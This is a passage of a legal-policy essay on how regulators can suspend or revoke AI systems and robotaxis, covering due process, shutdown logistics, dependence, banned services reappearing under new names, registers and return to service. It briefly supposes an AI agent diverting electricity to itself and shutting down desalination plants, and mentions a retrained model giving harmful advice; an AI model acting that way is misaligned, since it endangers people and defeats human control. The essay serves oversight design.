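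None of these protections helped Anthropic in June 2026, because it held no licence for the Commerce Department to withdraw. Congress has also exempted export controls from section 558 and from the usual statute for challenging agency decisions in court. Perez notes that US law does not settle who may halt an AI system or on what evidence. A company's procedural rights therefore depend on which older law the government uses.

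Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act applies to orders against risky systems, requires an authority to state the exact grounds for its order. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. If the authority allows the minimum ten working days for comments and the maximum 15 working days for the company to comply, a faulty system can stay in use for five weeks. The US Constitution sets no minimum number of days, but it similarly lets an authority act first in an emergency and hear the company afterwards.

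### Two orders against one robotaxi company

Suppose a company would lose $500,000 a week if its cars could not use freeways, and $10 million a week if they could not operate at all. Its cars have been driving into closed freeway lanes as often as Waymo's did in autumn 2026, so the regulator expects them to do so about six more times in the 21 days before a hearing. There is a one-in-five chance that the regulator is wrong, perhaps because a recent update has already fixed the fault, and the hearing will settle whether the regulator is right.

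An immediate freeway restriction should pass the three-factor test. The company would lose $1.5 million over the 21 days but keep most of its business. The risk of error is modest because video and logs show where the cars went. The government's interest is strong because road crews are at risk every day. Acting first would cost the company an expected $300,000 (a fifth of $1.5 million), while waiting would allow about five entries on average. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure US transport officials use, acting first is better if more than about one entry in 200 would kill somebody. Courts do not do this arithmetic, but *Barchi* and *Montrym* suggest that they would allow the restriction.

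Permanent revocation of the whole permit is different on all three factors. The company would lose its entire business in the state. The decision would depend on whether the company can be trusted to fix its cars, and the U.S. Supreme Court has recognised that written evidence is a poor substitute for a hearing when a decision depends on somebody's credibility. The regulator would also gain almost nothing by revoking the permit 21 days before the hearing, because the freeway restriction already prevents the entries. Revoking it that early would have an expected cost of $6 million.

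Before it loses its permit, the company should see the evidence, question the agency's experts and get a decision from somebody who did not bring the case. California's rules allow the DMV to revoke a permit immediately, but suspending it at once and revoking it only after a hearing would be easier to defend legally. Even if the whole fleet were dangerous, an immediate suspension would protect the public as well as an immediate revocation.

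### Secret, private and technical evidence

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but not the classified evidence.

Much of the sensitive evidence about AI can be shown to the company. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, but the developer has to know the method to block it. If the evidence is classified, a judge can read it privately, or a lawyer with security clearance can answer it on the company's behalf. Both are poor substitutes for showing the company the evidence, because even a cleared lawyer may not be able to discuss it with the company's engineers, who are most likely to spot a technical mistake.

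More often, the company holds the evidence the regulator needs. In Eldridge's case the agency had the medical reports on file, whereas the DMV has to get Waymo's logs from Waymo. Barchi's case offers a reasonable solution. Because the trainer was responsible for guarding the horse, New York presumed from the positive drug test that he was at fault and left him to rebut this. A regulator could similarly presume from a video of one car in a closed lane that the fleet's shared software was to blame, and let the company rebut this with its logs. A company that withheld the logs would stay suspended. But the company must realistically be able to disprove the presumption, so it can't be required to prove that its cars will never make a mistake.

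A hearing officer can see in a video that a car drove between two cones, but cannot tell from a neural network's weights, even with full access to them, whether an update has fixed the fault. In Eldridge's case, the Court accepted written evidence because medical reports were usually "routine, standard, and unbiased". A robotaxi company's safety case is none of these, since the company writes it about its own product. The hearing officer should appoint an independent expert and have both sides agree on a test in advance, including the software version and what counts as a pass. The expert could then replay the recorded closures and stage some new ones.

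Clear rules would leave less to interpret. In *Love*, the U.S. Supreme Court praised Illinois for relying on fixed rules instead of judging each driver's "disrespect" for traffic laws. The DMV could set an error rate at lane closures that triggers a restriction and a lower one that ends it. The hearing would then mostly concern the error count. The DMV would still need a general power to act on unforeseen hazards.

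### When one failure stops a whole industry

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, which stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued. It held no drilling permit, so it relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the halt on June 22, 2010, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He found that the Interior Department had not explained why one rig's failure showed that the others were dangerous, or why it had set the cutoff at a depth of 500 feet. The department's report also gave the impression that outside experts had endorsed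 the halt, when several disagreed with it.

Twenty days later, Salazar issued a new suspension that applied to rigs with particular kinds of equipment instead of to a depth of water. The drilling industry had won a fuller explanation, but it still lost most of the summer to the suspensions. The new one was due to run until November 30, but Salazar lifted it on October 12. Feldman held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

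Before halting every robotaxi company because one company's cars had driven into closed lanes, a regulator would need evidence that the others shared the fault. A common software supplier would be good evidence. Otherwise, the regulator could give each company a week to pass a staged lane closure and suspend those that failed. The check can be much faster with language models. Officials who learn of a new way around one model's safeguards can try it on other companies' models before ordering any of those offline.

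### Act first or hear first

A faulty driving program can make the same mistake in every car that runs it, and an AI agent can make thousands of calls before a hearing begins. A right to a hearing before suspension would also encourage delay. In *Montrym*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that drivers would demand hearings to keep their licences a little longer, and a company earning $10 million a week would have a much stronger reason to do so.

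On the other side, agencies are slow to admit a mistake once they have acted, as the TLC's record shows, where New York's drivers waited almost two decades for a settlement. A start-up with three months' cash may not survive until its hearing, even if it would win. Regulators also tend to get more blame for an accident they failed to prevent than for a business they closed by mistake, so they have reason to suspend too readily.

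When harm is imminent and a narrow order would prevent it, an agency should issue the order before holding a hearing, but the order should lapse within weeks unless the agency proves its case. California instead requires the manufacturer to show why an immediate suspension should not continue. That is reasonable while only the manufacturer has the evidence, but much less reasonable once it has given the agency its logs.

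Even in an emergency, officials can usually spare an hour to hear from the company. Barchi's suspension began 16 days after he learned of the drug test, and investigators heard his side more than once. If officials had asked Anthropic how it would comply before the order against Fable 5, they would have learned that it could not sort its users by nationality.

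## Carrying out a revocation: dependent users, copies and return to service

None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. These gaps matter most when people depend on the system or when its operator can bring it back under another name.

### Stopped robotaxis in a dark city

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog that delayed some replies. If 800 cars ask at once and 40 staff each need 30 seconds per request, the last car waits ten minutes.

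Stopped cars also blocked one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the company's system treats each car separately.

City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in Waymo's data, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That must be a count of stoppages rather than cars, because Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Waymo objected in a filing to the CPUC that some of the stoppages had ordinary causes,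 such as a congested merge.

The serious cases are harder to excuse. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation that had caused the power cut.

An order to halt every car where it stood could produce the same scene, though nobody had withdrawn Waymo's permission in that case. If such an order stranded 63 cars, and ten crews took 45 minutes to remove each one, clearing the streets would take more than five hours. A better order would stop new trips, let cars finish the trips under way and send them back to their depots in waves. Waymo did much the same once it paused the service. Cars should pull over at once only if the fault makes it dangerous to keep driving.

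Wherever a car stops, it should be out of traffic. Smith has argued for four years that merely pausing in a traffic lane should not count as reaching a safe condition. California has moved in that direction. Since April 2026, companies have had to report each time a driverless car stops in an active lane and somebody has to retrieve it or take over the driving, according to the California Assembly. The report must state how long the car was there, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once.

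The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. A car that has lost contact cannot receive a suspension order, so it needs to be able to park safely on its own. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that ensure backup remote operations.

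### Ending tasks, telling users and keeping records

A system that has stopped may still be unsafe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that needed a locomotive's engine running. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

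An AI agent may also be in the middle of a task when its permission is revoked, such as monitoring a patient's heart rate or making a bank transfer. Its operator should decide in advance whether to finish, undo or hand over each kind of task. A transfer that has left one account should reach the other, an unsent order can lapse, and a nurse should take over monitoring the patient before the AI agent stops. The operator also needs to deal separately with queued jobs and any sub-agents working on them.

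Under US workplace law, when a court halts an operation that puts workers in imminent danger, people may stay to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner". An emergency order against an AI system should allow the same, with a deadline to prevent delay.

Users need to be told that the system has been stopped. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. Perez points out that the alarm had worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers that anyone had received it.

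San Francisco's officials had a similar problem during the power cut. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor was still asking after 8:24 p.m. whether its cars were completely off the roads, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). In a filing to the CPUC, San Francisco also complained that its 911 dispatchers had faced long waits.

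A good notice would give the time the system stops, list each user's unfinished tasks, and explain how to retrieve data and what to use instead. Software that depends on the system needs the same notice in machine-readable form, or it will keep sending requests that get no response.

Investigators will need detailed records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every AI agent's actions, messages and intermediate outputs, and giving each running copy an identifier so that investigators can tell identical copies apart. The operator should also keep the exact model, its instructions and its settings, because engineers cannot replay a failure without them. If the regulator wants the model deleted, an independent custodian could hold a sealed copy until the investigation and any appeal are over.

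### Why dependence makes regulators reluctant

Suppose an AI system renews 10,000 prescriptions a day, and a fault in it seriously harms two patients a day. Suppose also that one in every thousand patients who miss a renewal is seriously harmed. If doctors can take over 9,000 of the renewals, stopping the system leaves 1,000 patients a day without medicine and seriously harms one of them, so the regulator should stop it. If doctors have since reorganised their work and can take over only 5,000, stopping the system seriously harms five patients a day, so the regulator does less harm by leaving it on, even though the fault is the same.

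Revocation becomes unusable when the alternative to the system disappears, for example because taxi drivers have found other jobs or staff have forgotten how to do the work. The system's size alone is not the problem. If twice as many patients used it and doctors had twice the spare capacity, the harm from stopping and the harm from continuing would both double, leaving their ratio unchanged.

Perez imagines an extreme case in which an AI agent that allocates electricity diverts power to itself and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Switching off the agent would not restart the plants, which would need days to recover. Relying on one source is a real danger, as Israel found in early September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of its desalination capacity.

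When no alternative is large enough to replace a company's service, regulators in effect cannot revoke its permit. They should therefore deal with dependence while the company is growing. Before a robotaxi fleet doubles, its operator could have to show how the city would manage without it. Hospitals could work without an AI system for one planned day a year, which would test the fallback and reduce the system's annual service by about 0.3%. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers mass dependence on driverless cars and includes local officials.

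When no fallback exists, a regulator can still restrict the dangerous part of the system's operation, as California did with Waymo on freeways. Meanwhile, others can rebuild the capacity to replace the rest.

### One banned service, four possible targets

Suppose a regulator bans the prescription service, and six weeks later a new company offers the same service under a new name. The old company's technical chief runs the new company, the old company's main investor owns most of it, and its model is the old model with one more day of training. Whether the ban applies to the new service depends on what the regulator banned.

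If the ban names only the old company, the new one can continue operating because it is a separate legal person. The ban may also stop the old company's harmless appointment reminders.

US transport regulators have experience with companies that reopen under a new identity to avoid a shutdown order. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. The bus belonged to the successor of a company that federal regulators had ordered off the road weeks earlier. Federal rules now allow the regulator to shut down a "reincarnated" carrier that exists to avoid an earlier order. Officials look for shared owners, managers, vehicles, addresses and customers. For an AI company, regulators could also check for shared models, training data and computing accounts.

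Banning the model version works even less well, since a day's training produces a different file. If the regulator banned version 3.0, the old company could release version 3.1 the next day without changing its name. The ban could cover every model derived from the old one, as the order against Rite Aid did, but the regulator would have to prove that a new model came from the banned one.

Shared mistakes would again be good evidence that the new model was derived from the old one. Suppose the old model failed 50 unusual test cases, and independently built models usually fail about five of them. If the new model fails 45, coincidence is an implausible explanation. But both companies may have started from the same published model, so the regulator should test the published model too. A ban on derived models could also apply to a hospital that had retrained the banned model to translate leaflets.

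Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would attach permission to the deployed service. He defines a deployment as

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U),

where M is the model, D its data, A the actions it can take, H the human supervision, C the technical controls and U the intended use. Each deployment needs its own certificate for each jurisdiction. The new company would have none, so it could not start until it had applied, and the regulator would not have to prove that the old ban covered it.

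This advantage disappears where the law requires no permission in advance. There, a ban on the service would have to cover slightly altered versions. The new company could hire a doctor to approve each renewal in six seconds and argue that its service is now supervised. The regulator should ask whether the change removes the fault. Six seconds is too short to check for dangerous drug combinations.

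A ban on the people in control would cover the technical chief and the investor. It would not help if the old company sold its model to strangers, and a ban drafted too broadly could end the career of a junior engineer who had no say. US federal injunctions already bind a company's officers and employees, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them.

The regulator should ban the service and any system that has the same fault, and require the people who controlled the service to disclose that role in any later application. If the new company involves the same people or uses the same model, it should have to show that it has fixed the fault before it starts operating. The original order should include all of this, because a court might otherwise read it as narrowly as the appeals court read the injunction in the drilling case.

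### Registers, identifiers and public logs

Outsiders also need a way to find out about a ban. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes one register for the most advanced models and another for AI agents. To register a model, a developer would confidentially tell the government about the model's size, training data, tests and known risks. The agent register would be public and, under one version of the law, would link each agent to a person or company that others can sue.

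Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. Businesses dealing with an AI agent could have the same duty. Suspending a registration would act as an "off-switch", because customers would face penalties for continuing to use the model. This is the best feature of the proposal, because it works even if the banned company disobeys, and it also works against foreign developers who want to sell in the country.

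The check fails when there is no seller or customer to make it, as when a business downloads an open-weight model and runs it internally. Hadfield leaves open whether such a business should have to check. She considered the question less pressing because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. That reason is out of date, since the best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones.

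*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ID for each instance, meaning one running copy of an AI agent with its own user, memory and tools. The ID could carry certificates about the instance's abilities and link it to a legally responsible person and any sub-agents it had started. A shop could then refuse one misbehaving instance, or every instance that a banned company runs. An ordinary access token cannot do this across several services, because each service issues its own.

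Thieves can steal IDs, and users can modify an AI agent and run it without one. Certificates are limited because nobody knows how to verify some claims about how an AI system will behave. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

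Saparning's certificates would show an expiry date and whether anyone had revoked them. Revocations would appear in a public log, so that a hospital, its insurer and the regulator would all see the same entry. The log would also record a digital fingerprint of the evidence behind each certificate. Anyone checking the fingerprint could detect later edits to an audit report, but not whether the report was false when the auditor signed it.

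Saparning would let software suspend a certificate automatically, but automatic suspension requires more careful definitions than he gives. A deployment passes if the lowest of its scores for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability reaches a threshold. But he defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so read literally, a system could fail because its risk is low. He presumably means a high score to indicate low risk. He also expects the company that runs the scheme to earn "economic rents", which is a good reason for a public body to keep the log.

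None of these tools would by itself reveal that the new prescription company was using the banned model. The company would have to declare where its model came from, and the regulator would have to check the declaration against the old model's stored answers. Reports on how systems behave in use would also help, because the regulator would have a reason to investigate if the same dangerous drug combinations reappeared. An article in AI Frontiers, drawing on an August 2026 workshop that Hadfield co-hosted, proposes "model deployment cards" for such reporting.

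### Uber's move to Arizona

On December 14, 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with a person at the wheel. The company had no California test permit and argued that it didn't need one because the person still had to supervise the car. A week later, the California DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. The next day, Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, where the governor welcomed the company.

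California had removed Uber's cars from its own roads, which was all it had the power to do. It wanted Uber to apply for a permit, which the company obtained in March 2017. Because California had not found the cars unsafe, Arizona ignored only a decision about permits.

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, and the governor suspended the company's tests in the state. Honouring California's revocation in Arizona would probably not have kept the car off the road, because by then Uber held the permit it had lacked in 2016.

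If California bans an AI service, the operator can keep serving the rest of the world from the same computers, without having to ship anything. California can protect its own residents by making local buyers check a register, but it cannot protect people elsewhere.

Governments could agree to recognise each other's revocations. US states already check a national register before licensing a driver, which makes it harder for someone who has lost a licence in one state to get another elsewhere. For AI systems, governments would first need a common identifier to be sure they were discussing the same system. They would have to share the reasons and evidence for each revocation, and the company would need a fair chance to contest it. Governments would also have to tell each other when they lifted a revocation.

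How widely a revocation applies across jurisdictions should depend on the reason for it. Saparning would let jurisdictions use the same evidence but set different thresholds. If one government discovers that a company faked its safety tests, every government that relied on those tests has a reason to act. If that government has only raised its own threshold, the others have no new information about the system.

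When one country revokes an AI system's permission to operate, regulators in other countries should have to obtain the evidence and make their own decision within days, suspending the system immediately if lives are at risk. Automatic recognition of foreign revocations would be dangerous, because a government could use it to shut a foreign competitor out of many countries at once.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

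Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. China grounded the model on March 11, 2019, and European regulators did so the next day. The FAA followed on March 13, before anyone had formally established the cause.

The FAA let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". It could also permit flights without passengers to repair or storage sites. It lifted the ban on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, but before carrying passengers, each aircraft still needed work that included new software, altered wiring, a sensor test and a test flight.

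Perez stresses that the FAA set no date for the fleet's return and did not make it wait for the accident investigations to finish. The FAA let the aircraft return once it had proof that the danger was gone. Waymo has to meet a similar condition before its cars return to California's freeways, and Anthropic had to block a known flaw before Fable 5 came back. Most, but not all, of the steps would work for AI systems.

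| Step | Boeing 737 MAX | Does it transfer to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The FAA stopped flights by US operators and in US airspace | Yes, if the operator can reach every copy |
| Investigation | Investigators traced the crashes to software that trusted one sensor | Partly: engineers can replay a failure without finding its cause |
| Fix | Boeing made the software compare two sensors | Partly: ordinary code is similar, but retraining a model can have side effects |
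| Validation | The FAA reviewed and flew the redesigned aircraft | Yes, but the tests must cover more than the fault |
| Conditional release | Each aircraft returned after completing the required work | Yes on the company's own servers, no for published weights |

An engineer can read a rule that compares two sensors and work out what it will do when they disagree, but nobody can yet work out what a large model will do by reading its weights. Hadfield describes a model that researchers retrained on insecure code. It then wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also advised someone unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. A company that retrains its prescription model to catch dangerous drug combinations should therefore have to show that the model has not become worse at anything else.

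As an equivalent to the flights without passengers, the repaired system could receive real requests and record what it would do, while doctors made the actual decisions. This would test it on current patients without putting them at risk.

The regulator could then return the system to service in stages. Suppose it would handle a million renewals a month at full volume. If it handles 1% of them for a month without a serious error, its serious error rate is probably below three in 10,000, which could still mean 300 serious errors a month at full volume. After another month without a serious error, this time at 10%, that figure falls to about 27. The regulator can decide at each stage whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and doctors would still be handling enough renewals to take over if it is not.

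Other regulators made their own decisions after the FAA's. The European regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. A company that runs an AI system in 30 countries could face 30 separate reviews. Sharing test results would avoid much of the repeated work, even if each government kept the final decision.

Aviation's timetable is the hardest part to copy. A 737 MAX was still a modern aircraft after being grounded for 20 months, but an AI model would be well out of date after that long. Its developer would probably want to return with a newer model that nobody had investigated. The conditions for return should therefore specify the fault and the test the system must pass, so that they apply to whichever model the developer brings back.
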